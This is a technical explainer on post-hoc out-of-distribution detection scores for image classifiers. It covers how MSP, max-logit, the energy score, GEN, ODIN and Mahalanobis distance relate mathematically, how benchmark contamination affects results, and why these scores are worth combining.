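# How out-of-distribution scores for neural classifiers relate to one another, and what that means for combining them

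## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a classifier that is already trained

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained model does not come from the distribution of its training data. Researchers call an input from the training distribution in-distribution (ID) and any other input out-of-distribution (OOD). Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where an OOD input is usually a picture of something missing from the classifier's list of classes, such as a car given to a classifier of animals. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, count a blurry picture of a dog as ID for a classifier with a dog class, because the right label is still on the list. The right response to an OOD input depends on the application. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, mention calling in a human, steering towards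 a safe state, or making no prediction.

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) sorts methods into those that change the training so that the network learns to reject unfamiliar inputs and those that compute a score from what a trained network already produces. The latter is called a post-hoc score. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) say that most practitioners prefer post-hoc scores because they require no retraining.

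### From an image to a predicted class

Take a photograph of a donut and a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Bagel is one of the classes and donut is not. All the layers except the last turn the pixels into a vector $h$ of features, which in ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, has 2,048 entries. The last layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each class $k$, and from them it computes one raw output per class, the logit:

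$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit. Suppose there were only three classes, and the donut produced logits of 5 for bagel, 3 for pretzel and 1 for plate. The exponentials are about 148, 20 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and the classifier predicts "bagel".

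This procedure cannot answer "none of these". The probabilities cover only the known classes and must sum to one, so some known class always gets the highest probability, as Bendale and Boult (2015) pointed out early on in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. They also noted that adding an "other" class is of limited help, since nobody can collect training examples of every possible unknown object. The exponentials make it less likely that a donut's probability will be spread thinly over all 1,000 classes, because they turn a lead of two in the logits into a ratio of more than seven in the probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, remarked that a uniform output for an OOD input is therefore uncommon.

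Their main, more encouraging observation was that the top probability tends to be lower for OOD inputs than for correctly classified ones, even if it is seldom low in absolute terms. This maximum softmax probability (MSP) became the baseline against which researchers compare later scores. Some later scores use only the logits, as MSP does, and others use the features.

Any such score $s(x)$ becomes a detector when combined with a threshold $\lambda$. The detector accepts the input if $s(x) \geq \lambda$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. If the donut's score reaches the threshold, the classifier outputs "bagel" as usual. Throughout, a higher score means "more like the training data". Bitterwolf and colleagues use this convention, while Zhang and colleagues and Novello and colleagues use the opposite sign, so that a high score marks an OOD input.

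### Grading a detector

The following scores are invented. Five inputs are ID, five are OOD, and two different scores, A and B, rate each of them.

| Input | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| ID 1 | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| ID 2 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| ID 3 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| ID 4 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| ID 5 | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| OOD 1 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| OOD 2 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| OOD 3 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| OOD 4 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| OOD 5 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

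The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. The curve plots the share of ID inputs above a threshold against the share of OOD inputs above it, as the threshold moves. Five ID and five OOD inputs make 25 pairs. Under score A, the first four ID inputs score higher than all five OOD inputs, which accounts for 20 pairs. ID 5, at 4.2, scores higher than only three OOD inputs. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 92%, where guessing would give 50%.

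AUROC summarizes performance across every threshold, but a detector in use has just one. FPR95 sets the threshold to accept 95% of the ID inputs and measures the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted, so lower is better. With only five ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold for score A drops to 4.2. OOD 1 and OOD 2 both score above it, so FPR95 is 40%. Liang and colleagues (2017) used this definition in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* when they reported that ODIN, their refinement of the softmax baseline, reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

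FPR95 has a second definition, because many researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, treat the OOD inputs as the positives. It then means the share of ID inputs that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of the OOD inputs. On the toy data, catching all five OOD inputs with score A requires flagging everything at or below 6.8. The only ID input this flags is ID 5, so the same scores now have an FPR95 of 20%. The AUROC stays at 92%, since the pairs are the same whichever side counts as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) documents papers that cite one another while switching between the two definitions without comment. Both definitions are still in use. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID inputs as positive, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement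 learning, treats the anomalies as positive. Under either definition, a detector that carries no information has an FPR95 of about 95%, so an FPR95 of 70% is weak but better than chance.

### Only the ranking counts

Both measures depend on the order of the scores and on nothing else. Let $g$ be any strictly increasing function, and replace every score $s(x)$ by $g(s(x))$. For any two inputs $x$ and $y$,

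$$s(x) > s(y) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad g(s(x)) > g(s(y)),$$

so every one of the 25 pairs keeps its winner and the AUROC cannot move. FPR95 stays put too, because the threshold $g(\lambda)$ on the new scores accepts exactly the inputs that $\lambda$ accepted on the old ones. Exponentiating score A stretches its range from 1.3–9.1 to roughly 4–8,955 and changes neither result.

Two scores that rank all inputs identically are therefore the same detector, even if their formulas differ. For each threshold on one, some threshold on the other accepts the same inputs. The function $g$ must be fixed and depend only on the score. If it also depends on something else about the input, such as its other logits, the order can change.

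Scale matters when two scores are added, because the one with the wider range will dominate the sum. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) therefore subtract a mean from each score and divide by a standard deviation before adding. They point out that this does not change the AUROC of either score on its own.

Two scores can have the same AUROC but rank inputs differently. Like score A, score B orders 23 of the 25 pairs correctly and has an FPR95 of 40%, but it makes mistakes on different inputs. It scores ID 3 too low and OOD 3 and OOD 4 too high, whereas score A's mistakes involve ID 5, OOD 1 and OOD 2.

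### Near-OOD, far-OOD and the ImageNet test sets

A donut is harder for an ImageNet classifier to detect as out-of-distribution (OOD) than a close-up of knitted fabric. Researchers call OOD inputs near-OOD if they closely resemble the training classes and far-OOD otherwise. According to Shin and Kim, near-OOD inputs are harder to detect because they activate the feature directions typical of their predicted class much as real members of that class would, while far-OOD inputs largely fail to activate them.

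The ImageNet-1K benchmark in OpenOOD v1.5 uses 45,000 images from ImageNet's validation set as ID test inputs and five other image collections as OOD test inputs. It reserves another 5,000 validation images for tuning. Shin and Kim still use the same five OOD collections in 2026.

| Dataset | Group | Contents | Images before removals | Sampled images showing an ImageNet-1K class, per Bitterwolf and colleagues |
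|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K | 49,000 | 41.6% |
| NINCO | near | 64 hand-checked classes | 5,879 | none, by design |
| iNaturalist | far | 110 plant species | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| Textures | far | 47 kinds of pattern | 5,640 | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | far | varied web photographs | 17,632 | 4.9% |

For small datasets, Zhang and colleagues separated near-OOD from far-OOD data by meaning, so digits and textures count as far for a classifier of animals and vehicles. They found this impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 diverse classes, so there they grouped the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly means "hard for the detectors of 2023", and any gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results is partly a product of the grouping.

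As background to the table's last column, by 2021 researchers were assembling OOD test sets for ImageNet from existing collections by dropping categories whose names matched an ImageNet class. One popular set drew on Places, a collection of scenes, and kept 50 categories that its compilers believed were absent from ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each common test set and found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the Places sample. Some categories overlapped directly with ImageNet classes, as "hayfield" does with "hay". Other images contained ImageNet objects incidentally, such as the zebras that often appear in the "striped" pictures in Textures.

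These images count against good classifiers. In one example, a vision transformer (ViT) confidently recognised oranges in the background of a photograph of a flying fox. Orange is an ImageNet class, so the confidence was justified, but the evaluation counted it as an error. The weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and was credited with rejecting the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, the FPR95 of a ViT fell by more than half in some cases. The contamination had also hidden part of the difference between detectors. On the Places sample, removing it lowered the ViT's FPR95 by 26.3 points for the Mahalanobis distance, a feature-based score, and by 19.6 points for MSP.

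Their replacement was NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". They chose difficult classes that were clearly outside ImageNet's definitions, then examined every image themselves and discarded any that showed, or might show, an ImageNet object. Even the detector with the best average on NINCO, a ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 84% of the donuts at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, most often classifying them as bagels.

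OpenOOD v1.5 adopted NINCO but kept SSB-hard, and its near-OOD figure is the average over the two datasets, so SSB-hard supplies half of it. If 41.6% of all SSB-hard images are contaminated, as in the sample of 400 (with an error of about five points either way), even a detector that ranks every truly OOD image below every ID image would reach an AUROC of only about 79% on SSB-hard and an FPR95 of about 40%, assuming it treats contaminated images like any other ID image. A real detector can exceed 79% by giving contaminated images lower scores than ordinary ID images, which may happen just because the ImageNet object is small or half hidden. Small differences in near-OOD AUROC should therefore be treated with some caution.

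### Two scores at once

Researchers measure how alike two scores are with correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it reaches 1 only if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of their ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever both scores rank the inputs in the same order. Score A and its exponential have a Pearson correlation of 0.75 over the ten toy inputs and a Spearman correlation of exactly 1. Spearman correlation is more informative for detectors, because only the order of their scores matters.

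Adding score A to its own exponential achieves nothing, since the sum ranks the inputs as score A already did. Adding scores A and B, which have a Spearman correlation of 0.54, separates the toy data perfectly, with a lowest ID total of 12.1 and a highest OOD total of 10.0, but the toy numbers were chosen to produce that result. Real scores computed from one network share its features and often its logits, and Novello and colleagues found that some of the 28 scores they compared carried complementary information while others were redundant. What can using two scores add if they rank inputs nearly alike?

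## Max-logit, free energy and softmax confidence

MSP, max-logit and the energy score are three basic scores computed from a classifier's logits alone. An exact equation connects them, so any two of an image's scores determine the third. They can still rank the same images differently, and on some networks one of them performs much better than another.

### Three scores from one list of logits

For a classifier with $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the scores are

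$$\text{MSP} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{max-logit} = \max_k z_k, \qquad \text{energy score} = T \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}.$$

The logarithm is the natural one. The temperature $T$ is a positive number that the user chooses, and it equals 1 unless stated otherwise.

Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced MSP in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* and used it to flag both the classifier's own mistakes and OOD inputs. That dual use is also a weakness, since an image can get a low top probability just because two known classes look alike.

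*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed max-logit because a detector using MSP can flag familiar objects when many classes are similar. ImageNet has many classes that closely resemble one another, and a classifier may spread its probability over several of them even when the photograph is ordinary, which lowers MSP. The largest logit can stay high because logits do not have to sum to a fixed total.

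Their results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, max-logit and MSP had almost the same average AUROC, 90.2% and 90.1%. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, max-logit raised the AUROC from MSP's 80% to 87% on Textures and from 79% to 83% on Places365 scenes. They saw a similar effect when they scored individual pixels of street scenes. MSP dips along the border between two objects, where the classifier switches from one class to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that max-logit dips less because one class's logit can rise as the other's falls.

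Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They criticized MSP because a network can give very high softmax probabilities to inputs far from its training data. They wanted a score that follows the probability density of the inputs, meaning how common such images are in the training distribution, without training a separate density model.

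### Where the free energy comes from

The term "free energy" comes from statistical physics. When a system can be in any of several states and state $k$ has energy $E_k$, the probability of state $k$ at temperature $T$ is proportional to $e^{-E_k/T}$, so lower-energy states are more likely. The partition function is the sum of these exponentials over all states, and the Helmholtz free energy is $-T$ times its logarithm.

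Liu and colleagues treat the classes as the states and set the energy of class $k$ to $-z_k$. The physical formula for the probabilities then becomes softmax, and the free energy becomes

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}.$$

Familiar inputs should have low free energy. The energy score reverses the sign so that they score high.

The link to density needs one more step. From any energy function one can write down a density over inputs,

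$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)/T}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the total of the numerator over all possible images (assuming that the total is finite). Nobody can compute $Z$ for images, but it is the same for every input, so ranking images by energy score gives the same order as ranking them by this $p(x)$. That much is true by construction. It would be equally true of any other score put in place of $-E(x)$. Whether this $p(x)$ resembles the density of the training data is a separate matter.

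Liu and colleagues argue that training should raise the energy score of training images. The standard training loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and a training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. Because the correct class dominates the sum of exponentials in the energy score, the rise in its logit should outweigh the drop in the others.

A short calculation supports this for images the classifier gets right. If the logits could move freely, a small step of size $\eta$ would change the energy score (at $T = 1$) by about

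$$\eta \left( p_y - \sum_k p_k^2 \right).$$

The sum of squared probabilities cannot exceed the largest probability, so the change is never negative when $y$ is the predicted class. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.54, and the bracket is 0.16 if the first class is correct. If the third class is correct, the bracket is −0.44 and the step lowers the training image's energy score. In a real network, all images share the same weights, so a step for one image also changes the logits of others.

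However, the loss does not fully determine the energy score. Adding the same number $c(x)$ to all the logits of an image leaves the softmax probabilities, the predictions and the loss unchanged, but raises the energy score by $c(x)$. Two classifiers could therefore give identical probabilities for every image but completely different energy scores. The loss also covers only training images, so no term in it lowers the score of anything else. The argument that Liu and colleagues give shows only that training tends to raise the score on the training data, although they describe energy scores as "provably aligned with the density of inputs".

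A true density would probably not make a better detector either, so the energy score is better judged by its results than by the density argument. Liu and colleagues themselves cite evidence that deep generative models can assign high likelihood to OOD images. Their comparison includes JEM, a classifier also trained to model the density of its inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as the OOD data, JEM's likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.67, its softmax confidence 0.89, and the energy score of an ordinary classifier 0.91. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the original MSP experiments with showing that detection does not necessarily need a model of $p(x)$.

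### The equation

Taking the logarithm of MSP turns the division into a subtraction. With $T = 1$,

$$\log \text{MSP} = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j} = \text{max-logit} - \text{energy score}.$$

Liu and colleagues derived this relation and used it to argue against MSP. Max-logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels some of the signal. This concern is reasonable but doesn't prove that MSP is worse, since the subtraction can also cancel noise that the two scores share.

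Rearranged, the equation gives the exact distance between the energy score and max-logit:

$$\text{energy score} = \text{max-logit} + (-\log \text{MSP}).$$

The top probability lies between $1/K$, when all the logits are equal, and 1. So the energy score exceeds max-logit by between 0 and $\log K$, which is 2.30 for 10 classes and 6.91 for 1,000. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) states the bound for any temperature $T$, with $T \log K$ as the upper limit.

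When the classifier is confident, the distance covers only a small part of that range. It is below 0.11 whenever MSP is above 0.9, so max-logit and the energy score can rank two such images in opposite orders only if their max-logits are within 0.11 of each other. At an MSP of 0.3 the distance is 1.20, so when the classifier is unsure, the two scores can rank images differently even if their max-logits are further apart.

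Three small logit vectors show how the rankings can come apart:

| Logits | Max-logit | Energy score | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2, 1) | 8 | 8.003 | 99.7% |
| (8, 7.5, 7) | 8 | 8.680 | 50.6% |
| (5, 0, −1) | 5 | 5.009 | 99.1% |

Max-logit cannot separate the first two vectors. The second and third logits of (8, 7.5, 7) add to the sum, so the energy score ranks that vector highest and MSP ranks it lowest. If the image shows a dog that could belong to any of three similar breeds, MSP makes the mistake that Hendrycks and colleagues described. MSP is right to rank it lowest if the image shows an animal outside the list that looks a little like all three.

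MSP also gives (5, 0, −1) and (8, 2, 1) almost the same score, although their largest logits differ by three. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so (5, 0, −1) and (8, 3, 2) have identical probabilities. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe this as losing information about the absolute size of the logits. Max-logit and the energy score retain that size, which partly reflects the length of the feature vector.

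Liu and colleagues illustrate the loss with two real images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 image a softmax confidence of 1.0 and an SVHN image 0.99. The free energies were −11.19 and −7.11, so the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. The larger gap in energy doesn't show that energy separates the images better, because MSP also ranks the CIFAR-10 image higher and only the ranking counts. From the equation, the energy scores exceed the max-logits by only about 0.01 or less, so max-logit would have separated the two images just as well.

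With a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 across six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on Textures and SVHN, so most of the benefit appeared at the single threshold that FPR95 uses.

Liang and colleagues got a different result on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50:

| Score | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
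|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.2% | 89.8% |
| Max-logit | 48.2% | 89.9% |
| Energy score | 48.3% | 90.0% |

Max-logit and the energy score were nearly indistinguishable, as expected from the bound for a confident ten-class classifier. Their FPR95 differed by at most 0.13 points on each of the six OOD datasets. MSP had a much better FPR95 than either, whereas Liu and colleagues found the reverse. MSP was also better on the three OOD datasets that both groups used. The two groups used different networks and possibly different definitions of FPR95. Liang and colleagues define it as Liu and colleagues do, but they follow the OpenOOD protocol, which uses the other definition. AUROC doesn't depend on that definition, and it was almost the same for all three scores.

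### What temperature changes

The energy score approaches max-logit as the temperature $T$ goes to zero, because it exceeds max-logit by at most $T \log K$.

At high temperatures it turns into something less useful. When $T$ is large, every $z_j/T$ is close to zero and $e^{z_j/T}$ is approximately $1 + z_j/T$. Writing $\bar{z}$ for the mean of the logits,

$$T \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T} \approx T \log \left( K + \frac{K \bar{z}}{T} \right) \approx T \log K + \bar{z}.$$

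The term $T \log K$ is the same for every image, so the ranking approaches a ranking by mean logit. Liang and colleagues observe that ID and OOD images often have similar mean logits. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the mean logit as a detector on classifiers that can give an image several labels. The mean logit had an AUROC of 47.9% on one dataset and 55.5% on another, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while max-logit exceeded 90% on both.

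Dividing the logits by $T$ before softmax gives MSP a temperature too. As $T$ falls towards zero, the ranking of inputs depends only on the gap between the two largest logits. As $T$ grows, the ranking approaches that given by $\max_k z_k - \bar{z}$, the largest logit minus the mean.

The supplement to *GEN*, a 2023 paper named after the score it proposes, tests these effects. The table gives AUROC for ImageNet, averaged over four OOD datasets. According to the original caption, the figures are also averaged over six networks, but those at $T = 1$ match the figures for one network, the Swin Transformer.

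| Temperature | MSP | Max-logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.9% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 88.5% | 88.4% | 62.3% |
| 5 | 88.0% | 88.4% | 62.4% |

Dividing all logits by the same temperature $T$ doesn't change how max-logit ranks images, so its performance stays the same. The energy score nearly matches max-logit at $T = 0.2$ but performs much worse by $T = 2$. Liu and colleagues also found that raising $T$ from 1 towards 1,000 made their energy score worse, and they recommend $T = 1$. MSP, by contrast, does worse at low temperatures. Rounding may explain part of this, because many of the top probabilities round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked.

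The high-temperature form of MSP also exists as a score of its own. Liang and colleagues propose LogitGap, the average gap between the largest logit and each of the others:

$$\text{LogitGap} = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq \text{top}} (z_{\text{top}} - z_k) = \frac{K}{K-1} \left( z_{\text{top}} - \bar{z} \right).$$

The factor $K/(K-1)$ is a constant, so LogitGap ranks images exactly as MSP does in the high-temperature limit. Liang and colleagues give a theorem that LogitGap accepts no more OOD inputs than MSP does once the temperature exceeds $2(K-1)$. Any advantage must fade as the temperature rises further, because the two rankings converge. In practice they average over only the highest logits, 20% of them by default, because they consider the lowest ones mostly noise. In their CIFAR-10 test, LogitGap had an AUROC of 90.6%, against 89.8% for MSP at $T = 1$.

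### Opposite signs for the other logits

Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, explain the difference between the three scores by what each does with the logits below the largest. Exponentiating the energy score gives

$$e^{\text{energy score}} = e^{z_{\text{top}}} + \sum_{k \neq \text{top}} e^{z_k},$$

so the other logits count in favour of the input. In MSP they appear in the denominator and count against it. Max-logit leaves them out.

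The two effects are exact opposites. If the largest logit stays fixed and one of the others rises by a small amount $\delta$, the energy score rises by $p_k \delta$ and log MSP falls by the same amount. The same holds for larger changes. For example, going from logits (8, 2, 1) to (8, 7.5, 7) raises the energy score by 0.677 and lowers log MSP by 0.677.

The better sign depends on the network. Among images with the same max-logit, the energy score improves on max-logit if the ID images tend to have higher remaining logits, and the negative sign is better if the OOD images do. Shijo and colleagues tested three networks trained on ImageNet and averaged the results over six OOD datasets. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, in per cent.

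| Network | MSP | Max-logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8 / 75.7 | 80.3 / 74.8 | 86.1 / 73.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0 / 77.6 | 66.4 / 83.2 | 64.3 / 83.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2 / 83.7 | 47.9 / 83.6 | 48.7 / 82.2 |

The negative sign works better with ResNet-50d and the positive sign with MobileNetV3, by both FPR95 and AUROC. For the Swin Transformer, Shijo and colleagues conclude from the FPR95 that the largest logit is best used alone. The AUROC supports that less clearly, since MSP scores 0.1 points higher.

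CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, is another network for which the negative sign works better. Liang and colleagues found that its maximum logit tends to be lower for OOD images than for ID images, while its remaining logits tend to be higher. With ImageNet as the ID data, softmax confidence therefore had an average AUROC of 77.2%, against 74.8% for the energy score.

Shijo and colleagues go on to choose the signs separately for each network. Their method, ATLI, sorts each image's logits from largest to smallest and treats the logit at each rank as a separate OOD score. On two of their networks, for example, the 190th-largest logit separated ID from OOD images about as well as the largest did. To find the useful ranks without real OOD data, they make artificial outliers by blending pairs of training images and sampling unlikely feature vectors. They keep the best 10% of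 ranks and give each a plus sign if its logit is higher on training images than on the artificial outliers, or a minus sign otherwise. The final score is the standardised max-logit plus the average of the signed, standardised logits at those ranks.

Over six networks, this raised the average AUROC from 81.9% for max-logit to 86.9% and lowered FPR95 from 54.5% to 47.8%. Much of the gain remained without picking ranks for each network. Using the 10th to 80th logits for every network gave an AUROC of 86.8%, though the FPR95 was worse at 50.2% and Shijo and colleagues had picked that range after seeing results on real OOD data. The artificial outliers matter more, since the AUROC on ResNet-50d fell to 51.4% with only the sampled feature vectors and no blended images.

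The equation also means that, with MSP on a log scale, any weighted sum of the three basic scores equals a weighted sum of just max-logit and the energy score. The only real choice is how much weight, positive or negative, to give the other logits relative to the largest. ATLI does not have this limit because it handles the other logits rank by rank instead of as one sum.

### Entropy, GEN, KL-matching and ODIN

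MSP uses the top probability and ignores how the rest is divided. Entropy takes the division into account:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

The entropy $H$ of the softmax probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely, so the score is $-H$, which is higher for more familiar inputs. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. The entropy score therefore rates an input as more familiar when its probability is split between two classes than when it is spread over more. In *GEN*'s comparison, entropy had a higher average AUROC than MSP on all six networks, by between 0.8 and 2.6 points.

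GEN, short for generalized entropy, replaces the terms of the sum and keeps only the $M$ largest probabilities:

$$\text{GEN} = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k^{\gamma} (1 - p_k)^{\gamma}, \qquad p_1 \geq p_2 \geq \dots \geq p_K.$$

The usual settings for ImageNet are $\gamma = 0.1$ and $M = 100$. Such a small exponent greatly magnifies small probabilities. A class with a probability of 0.001 adds about 0.5 to the sum, more than half of what a class with a probability of 0.5 adds. In ordinary entropy, it adds about a fiftieth of what the more likely class adds. GEN therefore mainly measures how far the probabilities of the runner-up classes are from zero. The cut-off at $M$ excludes the hundreds of very unlikely classes that would otherwise dominate the sum. A similar cut-off improves the energy score on most of the networks in *GEN*, with a vision transformer as the exception.

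GEN averaged 85.7% AUROC over the six networks, compared with 81.6% for MSP and 83.1% for entropy. On two further OOD datasets, which were not used to choose $\gamma$ and $M$, its lead over MSP shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8. One of the two was drawn from Places, where Bitterwolf and colleagues found many ImageNet objects, so this contamination may hide some of the difference.

Entropy and GEN would not change if the classes swapped probabilities. KL-matching, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe in the appendix to their max-logit paper, depends on which classes are the runners-up. For each class $k$, it averages the probabilities over all validation images that the classifier assigns to $k$. The result is a template $d_k$ that records how the classifier typically divides its probability when it predicts that class. The score for a new image is

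$$-\min_k \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{d_{k,j}},$$

the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between distributions, from the closest template.

Suppose images predicted as "bagel" typically get 70% bagel, 28% pretzel and 2% plate. A new image with the same probabilities has a divergence of zero from the bagel template. One with 70% bagel, 2% pretzel and 28% plate has a divergence of 0.69, and will score lower unless it exactly matches another template. MSP, entropy and GEN give both images the same score. On ImageNet, KL-matching had an average AUROC of 88.7% and max-logit 87.2%, while max-logit was slightly better on FPR95. Hendrycks and colleagues chose max-logit for the rest of their work because it needs no validation images.

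ODIN, the 2017 refinement of the softmax baseline, changes the image before scoring it. It first computes the softmax probabilities at a high temperature. It then works backwards through the network to find how each pixel affects the top probability, and shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left( \nabla_x \log p_{\text{top}}(x; T) \right).$$

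ODIN's score is the top probability for the altered image $\tilde{x}$, at the same temperature. The method relies on the pixel shift raising this probability more for ID images than for OOD ones. Without the shift, ODIN would be MSP at a high temperature, which ranks images in nearly the same order as LogitGap. The shift adds information about how sensitive the output is to the input, which the logits of the original image do not contain.

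ODIN's drawback is that the user has to choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$. Hendrycks and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because it assumes these settings can be tuned for each source of OOD data. When they combined it with max-logit on ImageNet, average AUROC rose from 87.2% to 88.8%. In the CIFAR-10 test by Liang and colleagues, ODIN's average AUROC was 86.3%, more than three points below plain MSP.

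## Scores that read the features inside the network

If the feature vector $h$ changes at right angles to every class's weight vector, all the logits stay the same. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so $h$ can vary in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting max-logit, MSP or the energy score. A feature-based score can detect changes in those directions. A ViT-B/16 has only 768 features, so its 1,000 logits normally determine $h$ completely. On such a network, a feature-based score gets its extra information from the training set, which shows where ordinary features lie and how widely they spread.

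### Distance from the training features

The Mahalanobis score measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class mean, relative to the usual spread of the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It takes one pass through the labelled training set to average the features of each class $k$ into a mean $\mu_k$. Subtracting from each image's features the mean of its class leaves the variation within classes, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes that variation for all classes together. The squared distance to class $k$ and the score are

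$$d_k(h) = (h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k), \qquad \text{score} = -\min_k d_k(h).$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to displacements in directions where the training features vary little. A displacement of one unit adds 1 to the squared distance in a direction with standard deviation 1, but 100 in a direction with standard deviation 0.1.

Lee and colleagues justified the score with a link to softmax. Suppose that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, that all classes share the covariance $\Sigma$, and that all are equally common. Expanding the square gives

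$$d_k(h) = h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h - 2\,(w_k \cdot h + b_k), \qquad w_k = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k, \quad b_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k.$$

The bracket has the form of a logit, and applying softmax to these logits gives the correct class probabilities. The first term is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it. The Mahalanobis score keeps it:

$$-\min_k d_k(h) = 2 \times \text{max-logit} - h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h.$$

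For this idealised classifier, the Mahalanobis score is therefore max-logit with a penalty for large feature vectors. The penalty grows with the square of the vector's length, while max-logit grows at most linearly with the length, so the penalty outweighs max-logit far from the training data.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a softmax classifier can also be accurate when its features are far from Gaussian. Lee and colleagues claimed only that the features "might" be Gaussian.

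The original Mahalanobis method also shifted the pixels to raise the score, much as ODIN does, and added up Mahalanobis scores from several layers, using weights learned from validation samples. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the OOD data, the plain distance had an FPR95 of 45.5%. The pixel shift alone lowered this to 7.7%, the extra layers alone to 8.5%, and both together to 3.6%. Later papers usually use the name "Mahalanobis" for the plain distance on the final features, which is a much weaker detector in this test.

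**Relative Mahalanobis.** The plain distance often fails on near-OOD inputs. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, using CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. They split the squared distance into contributions from independent directions. In the 120 directions with the most variance, OOD images lay further out than ID images. The two groups looked alike in the many remaining directions, which contributed so much to the total that they obscured the difference.

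Their fix subtracts a background distance:

$$\text{score} = -\min_k \left[ d_k(h) - d_0(h) \right].$$

Here $d_0$ is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, regardless of class. Where the class means hardly differ, the two distances nearly cancel. This raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%.

The benefit mostly disappeared when Ren and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained networks on the ID data. A fine-tuned vision transformer did slightly better with the plain distance, though on genetic sequences the relative version was still 16 points ahead. Because of the cancellation, the relative version also largely fails to detect inputs that are unusual only in directions the classes share.

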